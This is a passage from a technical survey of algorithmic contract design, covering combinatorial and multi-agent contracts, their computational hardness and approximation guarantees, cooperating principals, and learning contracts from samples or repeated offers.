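In the 2024 lecture *Algorithmic Contract Design*, Feldman called gross substitutes a "frontier of tractability" for these problems. A year later, Feldman and Liat Yashin extended it to a larger class, ultra functions. For these, adding the task with the largest gain at each step gives the best set of every size, but the method has to continue even when a step brings a loss. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent does at least three of five tests, and otherwise fails. The ordinary greedy method stops immediately because the first test adds nothing. The extended method checks every size, so it can find that three tests are worthwhile. The agent may now add several tasks at once, but this also raises the sum of ranks, so the limit of n(n + 1)/2 still applies. The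 result does not carry over to teams, for which *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) proves that ultra rewards allow essentially no approximation guarantee.

In October 2025, the survey listed the question of exactly which reward functions allow an efficient solution as an open problem. Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues (2026) partly answer it in *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types*. They consider all functions for which a small change in prices leads the agent to add any number of tasks, drop any number, or swap one task for another. This class contains the gross-substitutes, ultra and supermodular functions, and the argument about ranks works for every function in it. They conjecture that, under mild conditions, no larger class has a polynomial limit on the number of critical values.

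Having few critical values is not enough for a fast algorithm if demand queries are hard to answer. Baldwin and colleagues can answer them quickly when a short list covers every way the agent's choice can change as prices change. Their algorithm starts with prices so high that the agent would do nothing, then lowers them to their actual levels one at a time. After each step, the best set either stays the same or changes in one of the listed ways, so the algorithm can find it using value queries. This makes it possible to compute contracts in polynomial time for some projects where some tasks replace each other and others reinforce each other. For example, page designs may replace each other, as may payment services, while designs and payment services reinforce each other.

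### Why diminishing returns make the problem hard

Submodular functions can be harder to handle than gross substitutes. *Combinatorial Contracts* constructs a submodular function for which every non-empty set of tasks is the agent's best response at some share, so listing the critical values takes exponentially many steps.

The same paper proves that computing the best contract is NP-hard with value queries, even when contributions simply add up until they reach a cap. A long list alone would not prove this, since a cleverer method might skip most of it. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given set add up to a target. In the resulting contract problems, only two shares can be optimal, but choosing between them requires finding the agent's best response, which is the hard part.

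Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023), in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts*, proved that approximation is hard too. With submodular rewards and value queries, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the principal's best payoff unless P = NP. In their proof, all tasks cost the same, each task reaches certain groups of customers, and the probability of success is the proportion of groups reached. It is NP-hard to tell whether a small set of tasks reaches every group or whether even getting close takes a much larger set. The principal can earn much more in the first case.

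An algorithm might output a good share without revealing what it earns, so this difference in payoffs does not complete the proof. Ezra and colleagues therefore add one more task, which the agent does only for a high share. Every good contract pays a low share and forgoes the extra task if a small set reaches everyone, and pays the high share otherwise. The share therefore shows whether such a set exists, which is NP-hard to decide. For XOS rewards, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm with value queries can achieve an approximation factor much better than √n, again unless P = NP.

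### Exact answers with demand queries

These proofs rely on the difficulty of working out the agent's response. *The Query Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) showed that the problem stays hard even when a demand query gives that response in a single step, because finding the exact optimum for submodular rewards can require exponentially many demand queries, whether or not P = NP.

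Their proof extends the equal-revenue pattern from the worst cases for linear contracts. The tasks cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so every set has a different total cost. The rewards ensure that every set is the agent's best response at some share and that the principal earns the same at each critical value. With two tasks, before scaling the rewards down to probabilities, the numbers are:

| Tasks the agent does | Cost | Expected reward | Share at which the set takes over | Principal's payoff |
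|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.62 | 0.618 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.96 | 0.747 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 5.19 | 0.807 | 1 |

Adding a tiny bonus to the reward of one secret set makes the share that induces this set the only optimal one, so the algorithm has to find the set. A value query reveals nothing unless it happens to be for that set.

A demand query compares all sets at once, but it reveals no more than about n² value queries do. At any given prices, only on the order of n² sets come close enough to the best for the tiny bonus to matter. An algorithm can work out which sets these are without any queries and then check each one with a value query. With 50 tasks, the bounds in the proof imply that any algorithm needs more than 50 billion demand queries on average in the worst case.

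Demand queries can still be far more powerful than value queries on other problems. In another construction from the same paper, each task costs 3/4 and adds 1 to the unscaled reward until the agent has done just under half of them. The next task adds 1/2, or almost 1 if it completes one secret combination. One demand query at suitable prices returns that combination, whereas finding it with value queries requires searching through exponentially many combinations.

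### Why a near-optimal share is easy to find

With demand queries, the principal can still get as close to her best payoff as she likes in polynomial time. *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (Deng, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a method that works for all subadditive rewards, including submodular ones. The method searches for the share the principal keeps, δ = 1 − α.

Let δ* be the best such share. If she keeps a share between (1 − ε)δ* and δ*, the agent gets at least as much as under the best contract, so the reward he produces is at least as high, and she earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of her best payoff, OPT. She can look for such a share by trying a series of shares, each 1 − ε times the one before, without knowing which set of tasks the best contract induces. But δ* may be extremely small, so she needs to know roughly where to start.

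The starting point comes from the highest possible welfare, W, which one query at α = 1 reveals. Let j be the task in the best contract's set that has the highest reward f(j) on its own. With subadditive rewards, the whole set is worth between f(j) and n · f(j). Deng and colleagues also prove that W is between OPT and n · OPT. Since OPT is δ* times the reward of the set, it follows that

W/(n² · f(j)) ≤ δ* ≤ W/f(j).

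Task j is not known in advance, so the algorithm tries each of the n tasks as j. With 50 tasks and an error of at most 1%, it tries about 780 shares per task, for a total of about 39,000 queries.

The bound W ≤ n · OPT, where W is the agent's payoff at α = 1, improves on the earlier bound for linear contracts, which would allow a factor of 2ⁿ here. As the share α rises from 0 to 1, the agent's payoff grows at a rate equal to the reward he produces, which is at most the sum of the rewards of the groups of tasks he has taken up so far. A group B that first appears at share a therefore contributes at most (1 − a)f(B) to W. The principal would earn at least that much by offering a, because the agent would then do all of B. Each group contains at least one new task, so there are at most n groups.

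This algorithm is compatible with the lower bound for exact solutions because the secret bonus is so small. Without the bonus, all the critical values earn the principal the same amount, so the principal loses almost nothing if the algorithm misses the secret set. Deng and colleagues show that a similar family of problems becomes hard again when the permitted error is only about 1/2ⁿ.

The result of Ezra and colleagues applies to algorithms that have only value queries, which generally cannot answer demand queries for submodular rewards in polynomial time. The approximation method is therefore useful only if the agent's responses can come from another source. The model already assumes that the agent finds his best response, although doing so is NP-hard for these rewards. Real agents may only come close, but if each response gives the agent a payoff within τ of his best, the principal still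 gets at least (1 − ε)OPT − 3τ/ε. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.0001, she loses at most a tenth of OPT plus 0.003.

### Costs that depend on the combination

Deng and colleagues also showed that the optimum can be approximated efficiently when costs are supermodular, a question Dütting, Feldman and colleagues had left open. Costs are supermodular if each further task is harder for an agent who is already doing more, perhaps because he is tired. Finding the exact optimum can then take exponentially many queries, even with additive rewards. Earlier methods found the right scale from the cost of a single task, which is a poor guide to the cost of a whole set when costs build up in this way. Deng and colleagues used the reward of a single task instead, so their guarantee holds for any costs. They developed and checked the proof with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Whether a similar guarantee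 is possible for arbitrary costs when rewards are not subadditive remains open.

Researchers have made less progress on the survey's other questions. The best possible approximation factors for submodular, XOS and subadditive rewards with value queries alone were still unknown in October 2025. The related work that Deng and colleagues reviewed in September 2026 does not determine them. The survey also asked for results on projects with more than two outcomes.

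## Paying teams, and agents with several principals

When several agents work on one project, the principal often sees only whether the project succeeded. An agent then collects his share of a success whether or not he contributed, so he may free-ride on the others' work. Holmström analysed this problem, known as moral hazard in teams, in 1982. In the combinatorial agency model of Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, each agent's own task is more likely to succeed if he makes an effort, and a logical rule determines from the individual results whether the project succeeds. Finding the best contract takes polynomial time if every task has to succeed, but is NP-hard if one success is enough.

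### What each agent has to be paid

*Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) replaced the logical rule with a general reward function. Each of n agents either works or does nothing, and agent i's cost of working is cᵢ. If the agents in a set S work, the project succeeds with probability f(S), and success is worth 1 to the principal. She promises agent i a share αᵢ of that reward, since paying agents when the project fails would not help her.

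Suppose she wants exactly the agents in S to work. If the others do so, agent i expects αᵢf(S) − cᵢ from working and αᵢf(S without i) from shirking. Write mᵢ(S) = f(S) − f(S without i) for his marginal contribution, the amount by which his work raises the probability of success. He works if

αᵢ ≥ cᵢ/mᵢ(S).

The cheapest contract pays each agent in S exactly this share and everyone else nothing. No agent can then gain by changing his own behavior alone, which makes the situation a Nash equilibrium. The principal's payoff is

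g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ/mᵢ(S)) · f(S),

where the sum runs over the agents in S. She can motivate any team in this way unless it includes an agent whose work costs him something and adds nothing. Her problem is to choose among up to 2ⁿ teams.

In an example from Dütting and colleagues, two agents each have a cost of 0.25 for working. The principal receives a reward of 1 if the project succeeds, which happens with probability 0.5 if one agent works and 0.75 if both do. An agent working alone raises the probability of success by 0.5, so he needs a share of 0.25/0.5 = 1/2 of the reward, and the principal earns 1/2 · 0.5 = 0.25 on average. If both work, each raises the probability by only 0.25 and needs a share of 0.25/0.25 = 1. The principal would then have to pay out twice the reward when the project succeeds and would lose 0.75 on average, so she hires only one agent.

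If the principal could see who worked, she would earn 0.25 with one agent or two, since the second adds exactly what he costs. When effort is hidden, hiring the second agent also makes the first more expensive, because the project now has a good chance of succeeding without the first agent's effort. As a result, g can fall and even turn negative as the team grows, although f never falls.

### Contributions that simply add up

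With additive rewards, agent i always adds the same amount fᵢ, so his share is cᵢ/fᵢ whoever else is on the team. Finding the best team is still NP-hard. Dütting and colleagues prove this by reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly half the total. Given numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 1, let agent i contribute aᵢ at a cost of aᵢ², so that his share is also aᵢ. A team whose numbers add up to x earns the principal (1 − x)x, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at x = 1/2. Finding the best team would therefore solve the partition problem.

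The principal can nevertheless get as close to the optimum as she likes in polynomial time. The algorithm tries each of the n agents as the one with the largest contribution, b, in the best team. It rounds every contribution down to a multiple of εb/n, which leaves only about n²/ε possible totals. For each total, it finds the team with the smallest sum of shares by considering one agent at a time, and then it picks the most profitable of these teams. Rounding lowers a team's total by at most εb, which is at most a fraction ε of the best team's reward.

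### Using prices to find a good team

If an agent's contribution depends on who else works, so does the agent's share, and the method for additive rewards fails. For submodular and XOS rewards, Dütting and colleagues found an algorithm that guarantees a constant fraction of the best payoff. Let F be the reward from the best team. Assume for now that the principal knows F and that each agent accounts for at most a tiny part of it.

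In the best team, the shares add up to at most 1, because otherwise the principal would lose money. The marginal contributions add up to at most F, which holds for all XOS rewards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it follows that

Σ √cᵢ ≤ √F.

The algorithm gives each agent a price pᵢ = ½√(cᵢF) and makes a demand query, which returns the team T with the highest reward minus total price. Nobody pays these prices, which only guide the search. The best team's prices add up to at most F/2, so T's reward must be at least F/2. Each member of T also adds at least his price to the reward, since removing him would otherwise increase the team's reward minus total price.

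High contributions keep payments low. If every agent in a team S contributes at least √(2cᵢf(S)), his share cᵢ/mᵢ(S) is at most mᵢ(S)/(2f(S)). These shares add up to at most 1/2, so the principal keeps at least half the reward. But the required contribution rises with f(S), and f(T) may be far too large for the agents in T to meet it.

Suppose 1,000 agents each add 0.001 to the probability of success at a cost of 0.000002, so each needs a 0.002 share of the reward. The best team has 250 agents, who together receive half the reward, and the principal earns 0.125. Each agent's price is about 0.00035, well below the 0.001 that the agent contributes. T therefore includes all 1,000 agents, whose shares add up to twice the reward.

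The algorithm solves this by removing agents from T until the reward is at most F/32. Removing agents never lowers the contributions of those who remain if rewards are submodular, but it can if they are XOS, so the order of removal matters. The algorithm always removes the agent whose contribution has shrunk most relative to its starting value. Dütting and colleagues prove that, at some point when the reward is between F/64 and F/32, each remaining agent still contributes at least half of his original amount. His contribution is then at least ¼√(cᵢF) = √(2cᵢ · F/32), which is high enough for the principal to keep half the reward, so she earns at least F/128.

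Since the principal does not know F, the algorithm tries a series of increasing guesses. It also considers hiring each agent alone, in case the best team depends on one important member. The approximation factor is then 258. In the example with 1,000 agents, cutting the reward to F/32 leaves a team of 7, which earns her about an eighteenth of the optimum.

In September 2026, *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* reduced the factor for submodular rewards from 258 to 3.287 by guessing the total payment as well as the reward. For algorithms limited to value queries, it reduced the factor from 642.7 to 6.128.

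### Limits on approximation

For submodular rewards, no algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. In Dütting and colleagues' proof, a hidden fifth of the agents are better team members than the rest. To get within a factor of 1.03 of the best payoff, an algorithm has to name a team that is no larger than this group and includes at least half of it. Almost no teams of that size qualify, and each value or demand query rules out too few of the teams that don't.

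Gross substitutes, which made the single-agent problem easy, do not remove this limit. *Settling the Complexity Landscape* considers projects in which each agent can fill at most one position and the reward comes from the best assignment of agents to positions. When an agent leaves, several others may have to change positions, so his contribution, and therefore his pay, may depend on the whole team. For these rewards, getting arbitrarily close to the optimum is NP-hard. It can be done in polynomial time for weighted matroid rank functions, another subclass of gross substitutes, because the principal never needs a team with redundant members, and each agent in a team with no redundancy contributes a fixed amount.

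The guarantees are much weaker for subadditive rewards. Hiring the best single agent earns at least 1/n of the optimum. Dütting and colleagues proved that no algorithm with polynomially many queries can guarantee a factor better than the order of √n. Their proof hides one team of just over half the agents and raises its reward slightly. That team is then about √n times as profitable as any other, but queries reveal almost nothing about its members. The reward function in the proof is within a constant factor of a submodular one, so a modest change in rewards can eliminate the stronger guarantee.

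The gap between √n and n remained open until November 2026, when *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gave an algorithm with a factor on the order of √n. Let F again be the reward from the best team. If some agent alone can produce a reward on the order of F/√n, hiring only him achieves this factor. Otherwise, the best team's total cost is low, because it is at most the largest reward any one member could produce alone. This bound holds because each agent's cost is at most his share times what he could produce alone, and the shares add up to at most 1.

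In that case, the algorithm divides the agents arbitrarily into about √n groups of about √n agents. It offers everyone in one group a share of 1/(4√n), which leaves the principal about three quarters of the reward, and uses a demand query to find which members would work. The groups split the best team into parts, and by subadditivity the rewards of these parts sum to at least F. Their costs are small, so at least one group produces a reward on the order of F/√n. The argument assumes that nobody in the best team receives more than half the reward. At most one agent can, and the algorithm handles that agent separately.

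### When each agent chooses several tasks

*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) lets each agent choose any combination of his own tasks. One share now has to motivate all of an agent's tasks, so the principal's payoff depends on which tasks belong to whom. Suppose success is worth 1, and each of four tasks adds 1/4 to its probability and costs 1/8. An agent with two of the tasks does both for a share of 1/2, which leaves the principal 1/4 on average. If she instead wants one task from each of two agents, the total cost and expected reward are the same, but she has to give each agent 1/2 and keeps nothing.

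A demand query does not take this into account, because it treats all tasks as separate items. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026), in *Equal-Pay Contracts*, used this weakness to prove that no algorithm with polynomially many value and demand queries can guarantee a constant factor for XOS rewards. The guarantees available with both kinds of query compare as follows:

| Reward function | One task per agent | Several tasks per agent |
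|---|---|---|
| Additive | As close to the optimum as desired | As close to the optimum as desired |
| Submodular | Factor 3.287 | Some constant factor |
| XOS | Factor 258 | No constant factor |
| Subadditive | Factor on the order of √n | Factor on the order of √n |
| Supermodular | No constant factor unless P = NP | No finite factor for deterministic algorithms unless P = NP, even with two agents |

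A contract can also have several equilibria. With one task per agent and submodular rewards, the principal can avoid this by paying everyone in the intended team slightly more than the minimum. If some of them shirk, each shirker would add at least as much by working as he would in the full team, so he prefers to work. This argument fails when agents can choose between tasks.

For example, a designer and a writer both work on a website. Each can do their own job well, which adds 0.4 to the probability of success at a cost of 0.04, or do the other's job passably, which adds 0.2 at a cost of 0.02. If both do the same job, only the better version counts. Suppose each gets a share of 0.12.

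| Who does what | Probability of success | Each agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does their own job | 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.608 |
| Each does the other's job | 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.304 |

Both rows are equilibria. In the second, if the designer also designed the site, replacing a passable design with a good one would add 0.2 to the probability of success, which is worth 0.024 to her but costs her 0.04. If she designed instead of writing, the probability would stay at 0.4 while her cost doubled. The principal could avoid the risk by hiring one agent to do both jobs for a share of 0.1, leaving the principal 0.54. In some other projects, according to *Combinatorial Contract Design*, no contract guarantees more than the payoff from the worse equilibrium.

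Every contract has at least one equilibrium. If all shares αᵢ are positive, any set of tasks S that maximizes f(S) − Σ c(Sᵢ)/αᵢ is an equilibrium, where c(Sᵢ) is the cost of agent i's tasks. Any switch of tasks that benefits an agent would also increase this expression, so no agent can gain by switching at the maximum. A single demand query finds such a set, but the principal may prefer a different equilibrium.

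### Contracts that work in every equilibrium

For submodular rewards, *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* nevertheless computes a contract that earns the principal a constant fraction of her best payoff in every equilibrium. The method relies on subset stability, a condition weaker than equilibrium. A set of tasks is subset stable under a contract if no agent would gain by dropping some of his tasks, even if he might gain by adding or switching tasks.

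The doubling lemma says that if S is subset stable and the principal doubles every share and adds a tiny amount, every equilibrium produces at least half the reward of S. Suppose that in an equilibrium E under the doubled shares, agent i is not doing some of his tasks in S. Then his doubled share of the reward those tasks would add to E does not cover their cost. By subset stability, his original share of the reward they contribute to S does cover it, so they would add at most half as much to E as they contribute to S. With submodular rewards, these contributions to S add up to at most f(S) over all agents, so adding all the missing tasks to E would raise its reward by at most f(S)/2. The enlarged set contains S, so its reward is at least f(S), and the reward of E is therefore at least f(S)/2.

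If no single agent is too important to the best contract, the algorithm finds a subset-stable set with a high reward whose shares add up to at most 1/4. It does this by approximately maximizing the reward minus, for each agent, a multiple of the square root of his total cost. These subtracted terms resemble the prices used for simpler teams. Doubling the shares brings their total to at most slightly more than 1/2, so the principal keeps at least about half of a good reward in every equilibrium. If one agent dominates, motivating him alone is enough for a constant-factor approximation.

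*Sources of Complexity* proves that finding a contract's best equilibrium can be hard even with two agents. The proof uses weighted matroid rank rewards, for which the principal has only polynomially many contracts to consider. When tasks reinforce each other, she can find the best equilibrium efficiently by starting with every task and letting agents drop those that aren't worth the effort. But with two agents she may have to consider exponentially many contracts, whereas a single agent with m such tasks has at most m critical values.

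The principal might also gain if agents randomize their choices or follow coordinated recommendations. For submodular and XOS rewards, this can improve her payoff by at most a constant factor. For subadditive rewards, *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) gives an example with one task per agent in which she earns on the order of √n times as much when agents randomize.

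### Budgets and equal pay

A principal may have to limit total payments to a share B of the reward. *Combinatorial Contract Design* reports that this limit can reduce her payoff by a factor proportional to 1/B, provided the budget is large enough to hire any single agent. With the 1,000 identical agents, a 5% limit reduces the best team from 250 agents to 25 and her payoff from 0.125 to about 0.024.

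With one task per agent, constant-factor algorithms still exist for XOS rewards under any budget, including when the principal wants to maximize welfare or the reward itself. A budget limits algorithms much more when agents choose several tasks. No polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee any finite factor for submodular rewards, although a constant factor remains possible for gross substitutes.

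Pay rules can also require that everyone hired receive the same share. Feldman and colleagues cite civil service pay scales and universities where every professor who wins a grant gets the same percentage supplement. Equal pay makes the computation easier when rewards are additive. If each agent has one task, the principal can try each agent's minimum share as the common share. For each such share and each number of hires, she picks the agents who contribute the most among those willing to work for that share. This finds the best equal-pay contract in polynomial time, whereas the problem without the equal-pay rule is NP-hard.

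Equal pay is costly when agents need very different shares. Suppose a project has three groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents. Each group as a whole adds 1/3 to the probability of success and needs 1/6 of the reward, divided equally among its members. With different pay for each group, the principal can hire everyone and earn 0.5. But the single agent needs a share ten times as large as each member of the middle group and a hundred times as large as each member of the largest group, so with equal pay the principal does best to hire only one group, which earns her 5/6 · 1/3 ≈ 0.28.

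A larger loss requires more groups and bigger differences between their sizes, so the number of agents has to grow very quickly. Feldman and colleagues prove that with n agents and XOS rewards, the loss factor is at most on the order of log n/log log n, even when agents choose several tasks. With natural logarithms, this expression is about 5 for a million agents, though the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor. The bound is tight even for additive rewards and one task per agent. For subadditive rewards, the loss factor can be on the order of √n.

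For submodular rewards, Feldman and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes within a constant factor of the best equal-pay contract. If the rule allows the highest share to be up to γ times the lowest, the guarantee weakens by at most a further factor of γ.

### Several principals with one agent

Sometimes several principals depend on the same agent. Economists have studied this since the 1980s as common agency. In the classic model, the agent takes one action that affects all the principals, who may want different actions, so their contracts compete. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) instead considers principals who want to maximize their total payoff, such as departments of an organization that use the same web services provider. The agent chooses a separate action for each principal, and the results are independent given those actions. The principals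 share their results and offer the agent one joint contract.

In their example, each of two principals has a job that is worth 1 if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 1/3 without effort and 1/2 with effort, which costs the agent 1/18. To induce effort, a principal acting alone has to pay the agent 1/3 if the job succeeds, and her expected profit is then 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3. Her expected profit is also 1/3 if she pays nothing, so the two principals earn 2/3 in total either way.

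Together, the principals can pay the agent 4/5 if both jobs succeed and nothing otherwise. If he puts effort into both jobs, he is paid with probability 1/4 and nets 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 on average. He nets the same with no effort, and less with effort on only one job. By the tie-breaking convention, he puts effort into both, and the principals earn 1 − 1/5 = 4/5.

Cooperation helps because two successes are stronger evidence of effort than one. Effort on one job makes success there 1.5 times as likely, and effort on both makes two successes 2.25 times as likely. The expected payment for both jobs therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

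Bhaskar and colleagues prove that cooperation can multiply the principals' total payoff by almost n, the number of actions the agent has for each job, but no more. Two identical principals are enough to reach this limit. The proof uses jobs much like the equal-revenue cases in which linear contracts perform worst. For example, if each job has three actions with success probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and costs of 0.97, 0.08 and 0, two principals acting separately earn about 0.022 in total. If they cooperate and pay 1.946 only when both jobs succeed, they earn 0.054 of a possible 0.06.

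As the number k of identical principals grows, they can capture almost all the welfare from any kind of job. They pay a single bonus if the proportions of results across all k jobs are close to what the desired action would produce. By the law of large numbers, an agent who takes this action every time almost certainly qualifies, while one who often takes actions with noticeably different results almost certainly does not. The bonus is k + 1 times the cost of the action on one job, which is only slightly more than the agent's total cost. The fraction of welfare the principals fail to capture shrinks at least as fast as √(log k/k).

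If the jobs are identical and each has a limited number of actions and outcomes, the best joint contract can be computed in time polynomial in the number of jobs, k. This is possible because, by symmetry, the contract only needs to depend on how often each outcome occurs among jobs meant to receive the same action. If the jobs differ, finding the best contract is NP-hard even with three actions and three outcomes per job.

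The principals gain nothing from cooperating if they use only linear contracts, since a share of the total reward is the sum of the same share of each reward. They also gain little if the joint payment must stay within a small fixed amount γ of what separate contracts would pay. If they earn P in total when acting alone, they can earn at most (√P + √(2γ))² + γ with such a contract, which is about 0.74 in the two-job example with γ = 0.001. But if the payment may differ by a constant factor, however close to 1, an almost n-fold gain is possible when the agent has enough actions.

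Joint contracts that pay only for combined success make the agent's income risky. In the two-job example, he works on both jobs but goes unpaid three times out of four. In the model, he does not mind this risk and can work fully for every principal at once. Bhaskar and colleagues leave open what happens when his total effort is limited, so that work for one principal takes time from another.

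## Learning a contract from data and from repeated offers

The methods so far require numbers that a new employer rarely has, such as the agent's costs, his outcome probabilities or the proportion of agents of each type. A principal can get such information by studying a sample of agents in detail and then offering everyone the same contract, or by posting contracts, watching the results and adjusting the terms as she goes. In both cases, the research below assumes that every agent best-responds to the current contract and does not plan ahead. Rewards and payments are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

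### Learning from a sample of agents

In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, Høgsgaard (2026) gives the example of a music platform that wants a new royalty model. It first tests several revenue shares on a small sample of musicians and records downloads and streams. It then has to choose one share for all its musicians, most of whom it has never studied.

*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the underlying model. The principal has a sample of agents whose types are drawn from an unknown distribution. She knows all of each sampled agent's costs and outcome probabilities, so she can work out how he would respond to any contract. She wants to find a contract whose expected payoff is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best in some class, such as all linear contracts. The obvious method is to pick the contract with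 the highest average payoff on the sample, but this contract may suit the sampled agents only by chance.

An example from the same paper shows why the principal needs a fairly large sample. Success is worth 1. Agent A succeeds half the time without any effort. Agent B succeeds half the time if he works, which costs him 1/4, and never if he doesn't. If the principal pays nothing, she earns 1/2 from A and 0 from B. If she pays a share of 1/2, she earns 1/4 from either. So she should pay only if more than half of all agents are like B. If 54% are like B and she pays nothing, she earns 0.02 less per agent than if she had paid the share. Avoiding such mistakes is as hard as telling which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes a number of samples proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε².

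### Pseudo-dimension

How many more samples she needs when she compares many contracts depends on how flexible the class is. A class of contracts *shatters* a set of types if we can give each type a payoff threshold such that, for every subset of the types, some contract in the class reaches the thresholds of exactly the types in that subset. The *pseudo-dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, linear contracts shatter the set of A and B with thresholds of 0.25 for A and 0.2 for B:

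| Share | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Thresholds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A only |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Both |
| 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | B only |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A class of contracts that shatters large sets can fit almost any pattern in the data, including accidental ones. By a standard theorem, if the class has pseudo-dimension d and payoffs are bounded, a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough to estimate the expected payoff of every contract in the class to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

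For linear contracts, Dütting and colleagues proved that d grows at most logarithmically with the number of critical values. To see why, suppose each type has at most k critical values. As the share goes from 0 to 1, the principal's payoff from a type can rise only at these values, so it can drop below a fixed threshold at most k + 1 times and rise back to it at most k times. N types therefore produce at most N(2k + 1) changes, and at most N(2k + 1) + 1 patterns of which payoffs reach their thresholds. Shattering N types requires 2ᴺ patterns, so N cannot be much larger than log₂ k.

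For an agent who chooses among 50 tasks with gross-substitutes rewards, the number of critical values k is at most 1,275, so linear contracts can shatter at most 15 types. Without any restriction on rewards, k could be nearly 2⁵⁰, but the limit on types rises only to 56. A large k can make the best share impossible to compute in practice while hardly affecting how much data the principal needs.

Contracts that set a separate payment for each of m outcomes have a pseudo-dimension of roughly m log n, where n is the number of actions. The data needed to learn a menu of contracts grows in proportion to the menu's size. If payments have no upper limit, the pseudo-dimension stays about the same, but no finite sample is enough once there are three outcomes. The standard theorem that bounds sample size using pseudo-dimension requires bounded payoffs, and a contract with a very high payment can lose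 any amount on a type too rare to appear in the sample.

### How large the sample has to be

The bound for linear contracts still depended on the number of actions, which the principal may not know. Dütting and colleagues could avoid this by considering only shares that are multiples of ε. Rounding a share up never lowers the reward the agent produces and gives the agent at most ε more of it, so some multiple of ε earns the principal within ε of what the best share would. But the sample size then included a ln(1/ε) term for the number of shares considered.

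In January 2026, Høgsgaard removed both terms, showing that a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε² is enough for linear contracts, however many actions and outcomes there are. The example with agents A and B shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With a sample of this size, the average payoffs of all linear contracts are close to their true expectations at once. Up to a constant, this takes no more data than checking a single contract chosen in advance. The proof relies on neighbouring shares mostly earning similar amounts from the same agents, which makes their sampling errors similar too. Checking each share separately would overstate the chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong.

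This settles how the sample size grows, but the constant in the theorem is large. For ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 12 million agents, while a textbook calculation for 41 evenly spaced shares gives the same guarantee with about 24,000 agents. Høgsgaard did not try to reduce the constant. A platform planning a pilot should use the textbook figure.

In 2023, Wang, Dütting and colleagues took a more experimental approach. They trained the neural network described earlier on examples of contracts and the principal's payoff from each, instead of on agents' types. Each linear piece of the trained network represents one action by the agent, so they could search the pieces for a good contract with standard optimization methods. This worked with fairly small training sets in their tests, but they did not prove how many samples would be enough.

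### Learning from outcomes alone

A principal who hires through an online platform usually cannot profile her workers beforehand. In the online version of the problem, a new agent arrives in each of T rounds. The principal posts a contract, the agent chooses the action that is best for him in that round, and she sees only the outcome. If her regret against the best single contract grows like Tˣ with x below 1, her average regret per round shrinks like 1/T¹⁻ˣ, so she learns very slowly when x is close to 1.

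Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan started this line of work with *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, first presented in 2014. Their algorithm divides the space of contracts into cubes and splits the promising ones into smaller cubes. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* that the algorithm had a guarantee only against a finite list of contracts under which pay never falls as results improve. The guarantee also assumed that, of any two actions, one is more likely to reach any given level of result. It remained unclear how much the principal could lose by trying only a finite list when the best contract is not on it.

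For linear contracts, the rounding argument answers this. Zhu and colleagues let the principal try shares spaced ε apart, which costs her at most ε per round, or εT in total. To choose among K options with random payoffs, she can use a standard method that favors options with high averages so far but gives rarely tried ones the benefit of the doubt. This costs about √(KT). With K = 1/ε, the total is about

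εT + √(T/ε),

and both terms equal T^(2/3) when ε = T^(−1/3). No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The lower bound comes from a simpler problem in which the principal offers a price for a task and each agent accepts if it covers his private cost. Leaving out constants and logarithms, she loses about 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 per round.

The principal can learn faster if her payoff has few jumps. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) treats the problem as a search among a limited number of linear pieces. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) report in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* that, with n actions and d types, the regret over T rounds is then of order √(ndT) if n is small compared with T.

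### Why general contracts are harder to learn

When the principal can set m payments separately, even the best contract on a very fine grid may earn much less than the optimal contract. In the website example (in its original units), the best contract, (0, 0, 3), earns the principal 3.5. Under the nearby contract (0, 0, 2.9), the agent does the passable job and the principal earns only 2.55.

The principal can, however, safely change the payments by giving the agent a small stake in her own payoff, as in the protected contracts described earlier. If she moves every payment 2% of the way towards the reward for that outcome, she keeps at least 98% of her old payoff. In this example, the payments change from (0, 0, 3) to (0, 0.02, 3.08), and she earns 3.43.

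Zhu and colleagues built their algorithm on this observation. A contract about ε from the optimum in the safe direction loses about ε, provided it deviates by no more than about ε² in the other directions. The contracts that achieve nearly the optimal payoff therefore form a narrow cone. Covering the space of contracts with such cones takes about 1/ε steps along the safe direction and 1/ε² in each of the m − 1 others, or (1/ε)^(2m−1) contracts in total. Balancing the two kinds of loss as before gives regret of order T^(1−1/(2m+1)).

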